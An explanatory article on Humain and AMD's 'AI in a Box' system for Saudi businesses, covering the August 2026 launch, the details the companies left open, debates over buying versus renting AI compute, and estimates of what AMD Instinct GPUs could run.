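# Humain and AMD's "AI in a Box" for Saudi companies

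## What Humain and AMD announced in August 2026

AI in a Box is a ready-made computing system for Saudi companies that are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI). Humain, an AI company that the Saudi state controls, and the US chipmaker AMD announced it on August 31, 2026, at the LEAP technology fair in Riyadh. Humain builds the system around AMD's chips and adds its own software and services. The system is meant to let a business start with one AI task and buy more computing power once that task has proved worthwhile. The companies published no price or hardware specification, so what a customer would get is still largely unknown.

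### Chips, models and data centers

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with the user's input. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the parameters until the output improves. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while inference for the staff of one company takes far less computing power. A product for beginners makes most sense as a machine for inference, perhaps with some light retraining on a company's own documents, though Humain and AMD have not said so explicitly.

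Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in bulk, so AI servers contain two kinds of chip. The CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. It has a modest number of fast, flexible cores, and in an AI server it runs the operating system, fetches data and assigns tasks. The GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that calculate at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same design suits AI models well, and GPUs do most of the calculations needed to run one.

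Some AI developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access over the internet, so customers' questions go to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. A company with enough hardware can run an open-weight model on its own equipment and keep its data in the building. The buyer of a small system therefore has fewer models to choose from than a customer who rents, because the buyer can use only an open-weight model or whatever model the seller supplies with the machine.

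The announcement contrasts AI in a Box with "hyperscale infrastructure", meaning very large data centers like those run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The industry measures a data center's capacity by the electricity it can draw. Official Saudi figures in Fortune (2026) put the capacity of all the kingdom's data centers at 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Hardly any company new to AI would build a hyperscale data center. It would ordinarily rent a small share of someone else's data center, and the launch statements don't compare AI in a Box with that option.

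### The two companies

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The state oil company Saudi Aramco holds a minority stake. Humain's chief executive is Tareq Amin, who earlier ran the Japanese phone network Rakuten Mobile. Humain divides its business into four layers: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. It builds data centers, rents out their computing power, develops models (the best known is ALLaM, which puts Arabic first) and offers programs that use those models, such as a free chat app. Humain advertises this as "full-stack" AI, meaning that one company supplies all four layers. Fortune reports that Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The 2030 target is about four times the capacity of all Saudi data centers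 in early 2026.

Humain also works with other chipmakers. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*, during the opening days of LEAP the company launched a cloud service on chips from Nvidia, AMD's main rival in GPUs. It also said that Adobe would move some of its AI work onto Humain machines with Qualcomm chips, and showed a laptop developed with Qualcomm. AI in a Box was a small item among these announcements. The Nvidia cloud already serves businesses and government bodies in the kingdom, so a Saudi company that wants to try AI can rent computing power from Humain instead of using the box.

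AMD, short for Advanced Micro Devices, is based in Santa Clara, California, and designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers. Lisa Su is its chair and chief executive. Its server CPUs are called EPYC and its data-center GPUs are called Instinct. Most of the attention in 2026 has gone to much bigger machines than AI in a Box. AMD's *AAI 2026* describes Helios, a rack-sized system of AMD chips, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Humain among the companies that have chosen it. Anthropic alone plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. Humain is therefore a large customer of AMD as well as its partner in AI in a Box, which is meant for smaller customers. The two companies have worked together since May 2025, when they agreed to invest up to $10 billion in AI computing, and they have since planned a joint venture with the network-equipment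 maker Cisco.

### The launch at LEAP

LEAP is an annual fair where technology companies and governments often announce deals. The fifth edition opened on Monday, August 31, 2026, and ran for four days, with Su and Amin among the speakers, according to Wamda's *LEAP 2026 opens in Riyadh for its fifth edition* (2026). It was held at the Riyadh Exhibition and Convention Center in Malham, where the organizers expected about 1,800 technology companies, as Arab News' *LEAP conference puts AI, emerging technologies in spotlight* (2026) reported beforehand. In March, the Saudi cabinet had declared 2026 the Year of AI. Humain's announcements led the fair's opening day.

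August 31 is the better-supported date for the public launch, though accounts differ by a day. Middle East AI News places the announcement on the first day of LEAP, which was August 31, and Arab News published its report at 14:53 Riyadh time that day. CairoScene's *KSA's HUMAIN Unveils 'AI in a Box' and AI-Native OS* (2026) and MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches AI in a Box and Targets HUMAIN OS Commercial Release* both give August 30. The two articles are similar enough that they may share a source, and the second credits another outlet, Waya. The earlier date may come from a press release written or circulated on the eve of the fair. LEAP's own opening release seems to have been written then, since Wamda carried it on August 31 with the doors opening "tomorrow".

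Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access* (2026), the fullest news account, describes a "turnkey" (assembled and ready to use) system for companies at an early stage with AI. The system combines AMD Instinct GPUs, AMD EPYC CPUs and what the companies call Humain's full-stack AI capabilities. Developing Telecoms' *New AI solution targets Saudi enterprise users*, which follows the companies' wording closely, adds that the product is for "entry-level use cases" and that Humain builds it. AMD's part, as far as anyone has described it, is to supply the processors.

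Humain and AMD give oil and gas, financial services and manufacturing as examples of industries where they expect buyers. They say companies can use the product to start deploying AI, test new applications, and give more employees access to AI tools. These uses are very general, and nobody at the launch tied a particular job to a particular industry, such as reading inspection reports at a refinery or answering customers' questions at a bank. That makes the product harder to judge, because a chat assistant for fifty office workers and a system that checks every item on a production line by camera make quite different demands on a machine.

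Amin's advice to customers was "Start with a workload. Prove the value. Scale from there." (A workload is a computing job.) Su said that high-performance computing "needs to be accessible to businesses of every size". Both executives argue that companies can start small, and they assume that the first step into AI has until now been too large for many Saudi companies.

On the same day, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced separately that a large group of AMD GPUs had begun serving Humain's customers from a site in Saudi Arabia. Su called it AMD's largest inference installation outside the United States, and Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during the year, Middle East AI News reported. The companies identified the chip in that installation as the Instinct MI355X. Their release also promised customers "greater control over where their data resides" (quoted in The National, 2026). News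 reports of AI in a Box don't mention the MI355X or that promise, so neither should be assumed to apply to the box.

### What the companies left open

The technology site tbreak noted at the time that AMD and Humain had given no price, hardware configuration or delivery date, and had named no Saudi business that would receive the system. It added that the offer covers companies based in Saudi Arabia, with nothing announced for the United Arab Emirates. The table lists several other gaps found by comparing the launch reports.

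| Detail | What the companies have published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | Purchase price, running fees, cost of support |
| Processors | The product lines, Instinct and EPYC | Which models, and how many of each |
| Software | "Full-stack AI capabilities" from Humain | Which programs, and who updates them |
| AI models | Nothing specific to the box | Whether ALLaM or any open-weight model comes with it |
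| Maker | Humain builds it | Who manufactures the server |
| Location | For companies in Saudi Arabia | The customer's own site or a Humain data center |
| Terms | Nothing | Sale, lease or subscription |
| Delivery | Nothing | First shipments, waiting times |
| Customers | Three example industries | Any named buyer or trial |

Of these gaps, the location of the machine has the widest consequences, since it affects the cost, the buyer's control over its data and the staff the buyer would need. The product's name and the word "turnkey" suggest a server in the customer's own building, but the companies never use the industry's term for this, "on-premises", in the reports of the launch. Their phrase "accessible AI compute" could equally describe rented data center capacity, and CairoScene writes of giving organizations access to computing infrastructure. Humain already runs a cloud business and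 could offer a fixed package of AMD machines from there. It could also own and manage equipment at the customer's site.

AMD gave much more detail about a similar product, Instinct Coder, which it announced on August 5, 2026, less than four weeks before LEAP (AMD, 2026). Instinct Coder is a turnkey system that helps programmers write software with AI, and it contains the same two families of chips as AI in a Box. AMD said that Supermicro's servers house the chips and Spectro Cloud's software manages them, and it explicitly called the system an on-premises platform. AMD may have said less about AI in a Box because Humain had not settled the design by the end of August, or because Humain means to fit each system to its buyer and so has no standard configuration to publish. It may also be up to Humain, as the builder, to release the details.

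Two days after the launch, w.media's *HUMAIN collaborates with Compal to drive Cloud-to-Edge AI expansion* (2026) reported that Humain had chosen Compal Electronics to develop and manufacture its AI infrastructure. Compal designs and makes hardware that other companies sell under their own names. It may therefore assemble the box, but so far this is a guess.

At the same fair, Humain presented Humain OS, an operating system it is developing with KORA Systems. The system is meant to decide whether an AI task should run on a device, on a company's own computers or in the cloud, based on privacy, cost and company policy. That would suit a customer who starts with a small machine and later needs a bigger one. Humain OS is not on sale yet, and CairoScene gives 2027 as the target, so an early buyer of AI in a Box could not count on having it. The companies have not said that the two products are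 connected.

The product's name varies between sources. News reports mostly use "AI in a Box". tbreak writes "AMD AI in a Box", which gives the impression of an AMD product, and Middle East AI News has "HUMAIN AI-in-a-box". AMD introduced a more formal name, "HUMAIN AI Application Platform, or AI-in-a-Box", in a post about its visit to Riyadh, written after the fair. The post's description lists Instinct GPUs, EPYC CPUs and unspecified "HUMAIN capabilities", much as the launch reports did, so it does not support reading "application platform" as a sign that software makes up more of the product than those reports suggest.

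AMD's post describes the intended buyers as business leaders who see the potential of AI but have yet to work out where to start and how to show a return before they spend more. AMD recommends that they begin with a clearly defined business problem, and it presents the product as a bridge between Saudi Arabia's national computing projects and everyday use in companies. The post gives none of the details missing from the table. However, AMD has published specifications for the individual Instinct GPUs it sells, which can be used to estimate roughly what a small machine with such chips could do. Any such estimate is an illustration, because the actual product may use different chips.

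## Four views of whether Saudi companies need such a machine

A Saudi company has to decide whether it needs a machine like AI in a Box at all, whatever chips the product turns out to contain. Humain and AMD think a beginner should start small, on a system built for the purpose. Cloud companies tell beginners to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. Saudi officials and other advocates of sovereign AI (AI whose data, computing and operation stay under a country's own control) care mostly about who holds the data and who runs the system. Some analysts doubt that computing power is what companies lack. Only Humain and AMD have made arguments about this product in particular. The others were discussing AI hardware in general, so their arguments apply only to the extent that the box resembles the machines they had in mind.

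### Start small on a dedicated machine

Amin argues for the product partly from history. "The most transformative technologies are the ones that eventually become accessible to everyone," he said, according to Arab News' account of the launch, and he thinks AI computing power is now going through that change. He advises starting with a workload, proving its value and scaling from there. Humain wants to make the route from that first workload to company-wide use "dramatically simpler". Su thinks AI will not have its full effect until high-performance computing reaches businesses of every size, and she expects the box to give more Saudi companies a chance to "innovate and grow".

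In its September post from LEAP, AMD adds that a company should choose "an architecture that can grow with the organization", but doesn't explain how the box would do this. Presumably a program that a company develops on a few Instinct GPUs would run with little change on the much larger Instinct installation that Humain already operates, so the company wouldn't have to start over when it outgrew the box.

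Su and Amin compare the box with hyperscale infrastructure, so their argument supports starting small but doesn't show that a small company should have its own machine. Tenry Fu, the chief executive of Spectro Cloud, AMD's software partner in Instinct Coder, has argued that companies should have their own GPUs, though he was speaking of GPUs in general. Asplund reports in *Tenry Fu, CEO of Spectro Cloud* that Fu expects 60% of AI work to run on companies' own premises. His reason is the spread of AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and call a model at each one. Agents can multiply a company's use of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI services bill, by ten or more. The company could do such recurring work on its own GPUs at "near-zero cost". That can only mean the cost of each extra answer, after the company has paid for the machine and the people who run it.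 Fu also assumes heavy, steady use, which a company new to AI doesn't have yet.

Companies may also want a machine nearby for reasons other than cost. The consulting firm Deloitte points out that some systems in factories and on oil rigs must respond within 10 milliseconds, which is too fast for a round trip to a distant cloud. Other work has to continue when the connection fails. Many companies also keep most of their data on their own premises and would rather run the AI there than send the data out. These needs are probably the best argument for the box in oil and gas and in manufacturing, two of the industries that Humain and AMD picked out. But the argument holds only if the machine is at the customer's site, which the two companies have not confirmed.

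### Rent, and buy no hardware

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes the general case for renting in *Six advantages of cloud computing*. A company that buys servers has to pay for them "before you know how you're going to use them". It must also guess how much capacity it will need, and a wrong guess leaves it with expensive machines standing idle or too little capacity for its staff. A company that rents pays for what it uses and can add or drop capacity within minutes. The provider can also charge less because it spreads its costs over a very large number of customers.

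AWS was writing about computing in general, but its point is awkward for Amin's advice. A company trying out its first workload, without knowing whether it will prove its value, has the least reason to commit to hardware. If it rents and the trial fails, it can stop paying instead of being left with a server.

Advocates of renting also worry that AI chips quickly become outdated. "When the hardware is obsolete in 18 months, ownership isn't control," argues TelcoDR, a firm that urges phone companies to move to the public cloud. Eighteen months seems too short an estimate for a company new to AI. A chip that can run a document-search tool today will still run it in three years, even if newer chips are faster and cheaper to use. The objection is stronger for a company that wants to keep up with the largest new models.

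ITPro's *GPU-as-a-service* reports related points from several specialists. Kevin O'Connor, founder of the security consultancy TKOResearch, asked why a company should manage the equipment behind a GPU when it can pay to use one, much as it pays for subscription software. Vasily Mazin of Mind Simulation Lab, an AI developer, said that ordinary company server rooms can't take the latest AI hardware because they were designed for 10 to 20 kilowatts per rack and the newest systems draw up to 150. He was describing top-end machines such as Nvidia's GB300, however, and an entry-level product could draw far less. Renting avoids the risk of a bad purchase only if the customer can leave the contract, and Mazin was also wary of some rental deals because companies are signing contracts for several years at peak prices while the chips lose value quickly.

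Humain itself rents out computing power. On the day it launched the box, AMD (2026) announced that Humain could now offer "GPU-as-a-service", the rental of GPUs over a network, on its new MI355X installation, for anything from training to inference. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce already runs business registration, inspections and fraud detection on Humain's separate Nvidia cloud, according to Middle East AI News. Humain has not explained which customers should take the box and which should rent. Customers will soon have foreign providers to choose from as well. Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* (2026) gave November as the date for Microsoft's Saudi cloud region (a group of data centers serving one area) and December for AWS's.

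The Saudi government has leaned toward renting computing for its own use. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) published a Cloud First Policy in October 2020, according to Arab News' *How cloud technology is accelerating Saudi Arabia’s digital transformation*. MCIT's *KSA Cloud First Policy* forbids civilian government bodies from buying or building new data center infrastructure, with some exceptions. The rule doesn't bind private companies, but MCIT's *Cloud First Policy* encourages them to adopt a similar one.

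### Keep control inside the country

Saudi officials tend to discuss AI as a matter of national capacity. Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, spoke in February 2026 of establishing AI as a "trusted national capability". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier gone further. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO* reports that he told a summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, because AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". In his view, a country that leaves this work to foreigners would get AI with other people's assumptions built in. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells the chips that such countries buy. His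 argument is also about nations, so it doesn't settle where an individual company, such as a bank in Jeddah, should keep its server.

AMD has applied the argument to individual companies. The market-research firm IDC (2026) and AMD invited senior Saudi technology managers to a dinner discussion in Riyadh, on the premise that today's infrastructure choices "will decide how much control they actually keep over their own AI future". AMD's talk was to cover "sovereign AI at scale without proprietary lock-in", meaning without depending on one supplier's closed technology. The pitch was for AMD hardware in general, and the invitation did not mention AI in a Box.

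AMD, Cisco and Humain made their fullest promise of control for the rented MI355X service, offering customers a say over where their data resides and more control over how they customize their models and how they deploy and govern their AI systems. If a cloud inside the kingdom can deliver all this, wanting control is not a reason to prefer a box.

How much a local cloud can deliver depends on what "control" means. For some purposes it may be enough that the data stays in Saudi Arabia. The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, welcomed the AWS region as a help to the country's AI plans, and MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) repeats Amazon's description of its regions as "sovereign-by-design". The National describes AI sovereignty more strictly, as a country's ability to operate its digital infrastructure with less reliance on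 other nations, and an American company's data center does little for that. Anders Mathiesen, who runs Thylander Data Centers in Denmark, told Deloitte that foreigners own all the hyperscale data centers in his country. He said his firm wanted to offer "something Danish for Danish companies", a standard of local ownership that Humain's cloud would meet in Saudi Arabia but Amazon's would not.

A box on the customer's own premises could go further than either, since the data would never have to leave the building. The customer's control would still depend on who administers the machine. If Humain's engineers can log in remotely to update it, the customer shares that control with Humain. All of these arrangements use chips designed by an American company, so none of them frees Saudi Arabia from reliance on the United States.

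### Computing power is not the shortage

Some analysts think the debate over boxes and clouds should start with whether Saudi Arabia has enough developers. Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure* (2026) argues that "Saudi Arabia can buy servers faster than it can create a base of developers," meaning people who can train, adapt, deploy and secure AI systems. On this view, the new data centers are worth little without companies that build useful products on them. The article covers the large projects announced at LEAP and doesn't mention AI in a Box, but the same reasoning applies to a single server.

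Consultants at Deloitte, a global firm, recommend that a company "consider the business need first and then build for it" rather than buy equipment and hope to find a use for it. They also think many firms would struggle to run their own AI machines because they lost the staff who understood data centers during years of moving to the cloud. Poor data can stop a project too. For example, a refinery that wants a model to answer questions about its inspection reports will get little from any machine while half of those reports are scanned paper in filing cabinets.

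The sellers accept much of this. AMD wrote in its post from LEAP that "infrastructure and human capability must advance together". It also started a training program for software developers on LEAP's opening day, with MCIT and the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Ruba Borno, an AWS executive, said of Amazon's Saudi investment that the country needs trained people as well as data centers (Arab News, *Why Amazon is betting big on Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions*). Amin called infrastructure "only the starting point" when discussing Humain's deal with Adobe (quoted by TelecomTV).

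Humain still says that demand for its data centers exceeds what it can supply. The skeptics could also be right, because ministries and AI developers may want more computing power than anyone in the kingdom can sell them, while a mid-sized manufacturer, the kind of customer AI in a Box is meant for, has no clear use for one server.

### Where the views fit together

Few of these people would insist on one answer for every company. At an event in June 2025, AMD (2025) said there is "no one-size-fits-all" in AI computing. Deloitte recommends using the cloud for experiments and sudden peaks, a company's own machines for steady, heavy inference, and small local computers where decisions must be immediate. Cloud companies now also install hardware at customers' sites. AWS sells "AI Factories", which it installs and manages in the customer's data center, and TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target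 hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* lists similar products from companies including Oracle, HPE, Lenovo and Dell. Amazon (2025) names Humain as a customer for such dedicated infrastructure.

The remaining disagreement is about when a company should have its own machines. Deloitte advises companies to experiment in the cloud and consider their own machines once their use is large and predictable. AWS likewise aims its AI Factories at organizations already running AI "at scale". Humain and AMD offer a dedicated system to companies just starting with AI, whose use is small and hard to predict. They may have good reasons, such as a low price or data that can't leave the building, but they haven't given them.

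The contrast would shrink if Humain kept the box in its own data center and charged by the month. Cloud companies already rent out whole machines that no other customer shares, and a hosted AI in a Box would be much the same, with Humain's software added. The customer would then be renting, and Humain would bear the risk of the machine sitting idle.

A ready-made system could also partly ease the shortage of skills. The customer would not have to choose or assemble components, and might not need its own hardware specialists if Humain provided support. Cloud companies promise the same benefits. With either product, somebody in the company still has to find a worthwhile use for it and prepare the data.

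The remaining disputes turn on five questions:

1. **Capability:** Can a small machine with AMD chips run good enough models, for enough people at once, to do the jobs that beginners have in mind?
2. **Cost:** How heavily must a company use its own machine before owning becomes cheaper than renting, and would a beginner use it that much?
3. **Law:** Do Saudi rules oblige companies to keep certain data in the kingdom or on their own premises, and would a local cloud satisfy them?
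4. **Demand:** Are Saudi companies held back by a lack of computing power, or by a lack of skills, usable data and clear purposes?
5. **Supply:** Can Humain and AMD obtain the chips, get US permission to ship them, and then deliver and support the machines?

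## What a small AMD machine can run

The Instinct GPUs that AMD already sells show roughly what a small machine of this kind could do. The calculations here are illustrations based on those chips' published specifications, and the real box may differ.

### The Instinct chips on sale in 2026

The Instinct MI355X, the chip in Humain's own data center, is the most powerful candidate. According to AMD, each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, can read 8 terabytes (TB, or 8,000 GB) per second from it, and draws up to 1,400 watts. The chip comes as a module for a board that holds eight, and AMD's datasheet lists 2.3 TB of combined memory for the board. Each GPU connects directly to the other seven, so a model too large for one can be split across all eight.

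The MI350X, a slightly slower version, has the same amount of memory and reads it at the same speed, according to AMD's brochure. The hardware news site Wccftech reports that it draws 1,000 watts and is air-cooled.

In May 2026 AMD announced the MI350P, a much smaller product that plugs into a standard slot in an ordinary server. ServeTheHome, which reviews server hardware, describes it as an MI350X cut in half. According to AMD, the card has 144 GB of memory, reads 4 TB per second and draws 600 watts, which the operator can lower to 450. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* notes that AMD had not offered a current Instinct chip as a plug-in card for nearly four years. Every generation in between needed a purpose-built chassis. AMD allows for up to eight cards per server, while Supermicro sells servers that hold up to ten and two EPYC CPUs.

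| GPU | Memory | Reading speed | Maximum power | Memory of eight | Power of eight | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | 2.3 TB | 11.2 kW | Liquid, for full power |
| MI350X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W | 2.3 TB | 8 kW | Air |
| MI350P | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 600 W | 1.15 TB | 4.8 kW | Air |

AMD's newest line, the MI400 series, is a less likely choice. AMD designed the MI455X specifically for Helios, its 72-GPU rack, and doesn't expect the MI430X, which is for scientific computing and sovereign AI, until 2027.

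The MI350P looks like the best match for AI in a Box. AMD (2026) recommends it to companies that need more than CPUs but "aren't ready to invest in dedicated GPU accelerator platforms", which is close to how Humain and AMD describe the box's buyers. This is still a guess, because Humain is already deploying AMD's larger GPUs by the thousand and may prefer to use those in the box.

### Fitting the model into memory

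A model runs fast only if all its parameters fit in the GPUs' own memory. The space they take is easy to work out:

*bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB, which would almost fill an MI350P. Most companies that run their own models therefore round the parameters to fewer bits, a step called quantization. At 4 bits, the same model takes 35 GB and leaves more than 100 GB of the card free. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, so a buyer would need to test the quantized version on its own work.

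The largest open-weight models need much more memory. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to install, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese technology site IT Home, puts the files at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Eight MI355X GPUs could hold the 4-bit version with about 0.9 TB to spare, or a model of 3 trillion parameters, which needs 1.5 TB. Eight MI350P cards, with 1.15 TB, could not hold even the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ten cards would have 1.44 TB, which would leave almost no memory for conversations.

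The model needs somewhat more than 1.4 TB, because only part of it is stored at 4 bits. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical article on the model's equally large predecessor, explains the arrangement. (SGLang is a program for running models on servers.) Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model in which most of the parameters sit in hundreds of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot stores the experts at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision. It also used the 4-bit experts during the later stages of training, so that the model could adjust to the rounding. This should lose less accuracy than compressing a finished model.

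A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different experts, so all the parameters have to stay loaded.

### Memory for the conversations

The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. For each token it has read or written, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so that it can refer back to that token later. Engineers call this store the KV cache. In a conventional model its size is:

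*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number*

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the model's successive stages of calculation, and each keeps its own store. The key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each set holds. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token.

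A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly 24,000 words of English, takes 10.7 GB of memory. Fifty such conversations at once take 537 GB, about 15 times the 35 GB that the model's weights take. Arabic text often breaks into more tokens than English text of the same length, so Saudi documents could fill the memory sooner.

A company new to AI would usually have a much lighter load. If fifty employees chat with the 70-billion-parameter model at once, each with 4,000 tokens of chat history, their conversations take about 66 GB of memory. The model's weights bring the total to 101 GB, so a single MI350P would be enough. Memory becomes a problem when staff load long reports or contracts into the conversation, or when agents run for hours and accumulate text.

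Some newer models need far less working memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the design and memory needs of dozens of open-weight models. Tencent's 295-billion-parameter model, released in April 2026, has the conventional design and needs the same 0.33 megabytes per token as the example. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly ten times larger but needs about a tenth of that. SGLang's article explains how Moonshot achieved this in Kimi K3. Only 24 of the model's 93 layers keep an entry for every token, and those entries are compressed. Each of the other 69 layers keeps a fixed-size summary, which it overwrites as the text goes on. These summaries can blur old details together, so Moonshot kept the 24 full layers to let the model look up exact passages.

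The table applies the arithmetic to the example and to four models in Raschka's list, assuming 4-bit weights and fifty conversations of 32,768 tokens each. It leaves out the fixed summaries and software overhead, so the last column is a minimum.

| Model | Weights | Fifty long conversations | MI350P cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters) | 13.5 GB | 107 GB | 1 |
| Conventional model, 70 billion | 35 GB | 537 GB | 4, completely full |
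| Nvidia's Nemotron model, 120 billion | 60 GB | 13 GB | 1 |
| Tencent's model, 295 billion | 148 GB | 537 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 55 GB | 11, more than one server holds |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would still fit on eight MI355X GPUs, though with less room to spare than the total suggests. In the setup SGLang describes, each GPU keeps its own copy of the conversations. Of its 288 GB, each GPU would use at least 175 GB for weights, about 55 GB for conversations and about 3 GB for summaries.

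The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice of hardware. The Nemotron model has more parameters than the conventional one but needs only a quarter as many cards. A buyer who knew only that the box "supports 70-billion-parameter models" would not know how many employees could use it.

Adapting a model to a company's own documents doesn't have to take much extra space either. Developers often freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Raschka lists a 934-megabyte adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model. Training an adapter takes more memory than running it, but a single MI350P could probably train one for a model of that size.

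### How fast it would answer

A conventional model reads all its parameters from memory once for each token it writes, so memory speed limits how fast a single user gets an answer. For the 35 GB model on one MI355X, the limit is 8,000 GB per second ÷ 35 GB, or about 230 tokens per second. On an MI350P it is about 115. Real systems are slower because no program keeps the memory busy all the time.

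Adding users slows the machine less than proportionally, because the GPU can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for everybody. It still has to read each person's KV cache. In the example of fifty employees on one MI350P, it reads about 101 GB for each round of tokens, which limits it to at most 40 rounds per second, or 40 tokens per second for each employee. Even half that speed is faster than most people read.

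Unlike when it writes an answer, the model can process all the tokens of a document together when it reads one, so the GPU's calculation speed sets the limit. A common rule of thumb is two calculations per parameter per token, or about 4.6 quadrillion for the 70-billion-parameter model to read a 32,768-token document. AMD rates the MI350P at 2,300 trillion calculations per second at 8-bit precision, so the employee would wait at least two seconds for the first word. If fifty employees submitted such documents together, the last would wait at least 100 seconds. A small machine will feel fast most of the day but slow when many people give it long documents at once.

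Agents put more load on the machine than people do. A person can start reading while the model is still writing, but an agent often has to finish one step before it can begin the next. At 40 tokens per second, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens for a task would take more than eight minutes. A company that wanted many agents working through the day would need more GPUs than it would estimate from its number of employees.

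Splitting a model across several MI350P cards also slows it down, because the cards have to exchange results after each layer. An MI355X has a separate link of about 150 GB per second to each of its seven neighbors, but an MI350P has a single connection of 128 GB per second, which also carries all its other traffic. The cards therefore work best with models that fit on one card, or with several independent copies of a model serving different groups of staff. AMD also plans to let operators divide a card into as many as four parts of 36 GB each, enough for four small models with separate users.

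The camera system on a factory production line, one of the uses that would suit Saudi manufacturers, has quite different requirements. Image-recognition models for one narrow task usually have far fewer than a billion parameters, so memory is hardly a constraint, but the machine has to keep up with the stream of images and respond within a fixed time. The MI350P has circuits for decoding video and could probably do the job, but so could a much smaller and cheaper GPU outside the Instinct line.

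### Power and cooling

Eight MI355X GPUs at full power draw 11.2 kilowatts (kW), about as much as seven or eight portable electric heaters. The CPUs, memory, network equipment and fans need additional power. Ordinary company server rooms can supply 10 to 20 kW per rack, according to figures the AI developer Vasily Mazin gave ITPro. A single MI355X server would use most or all of that, and it couldn't run at full power in a room at the lower end of the range.

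Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed from the room. According to AMD's datasheet, the MI355X needs liquid cooling to reach 1,400 watts. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips at about 2 liters per minute for each GPU, and a company without the pipes and pumps would have to install them. AMD allows the coolant to enter at up to 43°C, so a building in a mild climate could do without refrigeration. Riyadh's summer afternoons can be hotter than that, so a company there would still need a chiller for part of the year.

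Air-cooled versions are easier to place, and AMD offers both the MI350X and the MI355X for air cooling. But eight MI350X GPUs still draw 8 kW, and StorageReview notes that this class of machine needs a special chassis with a large enough power supply and enough airflow.

Eight MI350P cards draw 4.8 kW, or 3.6 kW at the lower power setting. A machine with two cards would comfortably serve the fifty employees in the example, and its GPUs would draw 1.2 kW. Most rooms that already hold a few servers could handle that load. AMD uses this to market the card, warning that large GPU platforms "can require expensive redesigns in data center power and cooling".

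If the box stands at the customer's site, the available power and cooling may therefore limit its size before the choice of models does. A bank with its own data center could consider the MI355X, but a mid-sized factory with one server cupboard would need something like the MI350P or have to keep the machine in Humain's building.

### AMD's software against Nvidia's

To use a GPU, a program needs software that translates its instructions for that chip. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and researchers have written AI programs for it since long before AMD was a serious competitor. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, differs from CUDA in being mostly open source, so anyone can read and change most of its code.

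Most companies would never write code for ROCm or CUDA directly. They use general tools such as PyTorch, which developers use to build most AI models, or vLLM, which runs finished models for many users at once. AMD says ROCm supports both from the day of each new release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page includes commands for starting the model with vLLM. In principle, then, a company with an MI355X server could install Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, with tools that AMD supports.

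Whether it would run well is less certain. New models increasingly use new kinds of calculation, and someone has to write efficient code for each kind on each make of chip. SGLang's article on Kimi K3 describes how Moonshot designed the arithmetic in its new layers to suit "Tensor Cores", Nvidia's name for the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. AMD's chips have similar circuits, but code tuned for one make may be slow on the other until somebody adapts it. The delay matters most to companies that want each new model as soon as it appears, and would hardly affect a company content with a model AMD has already tested.

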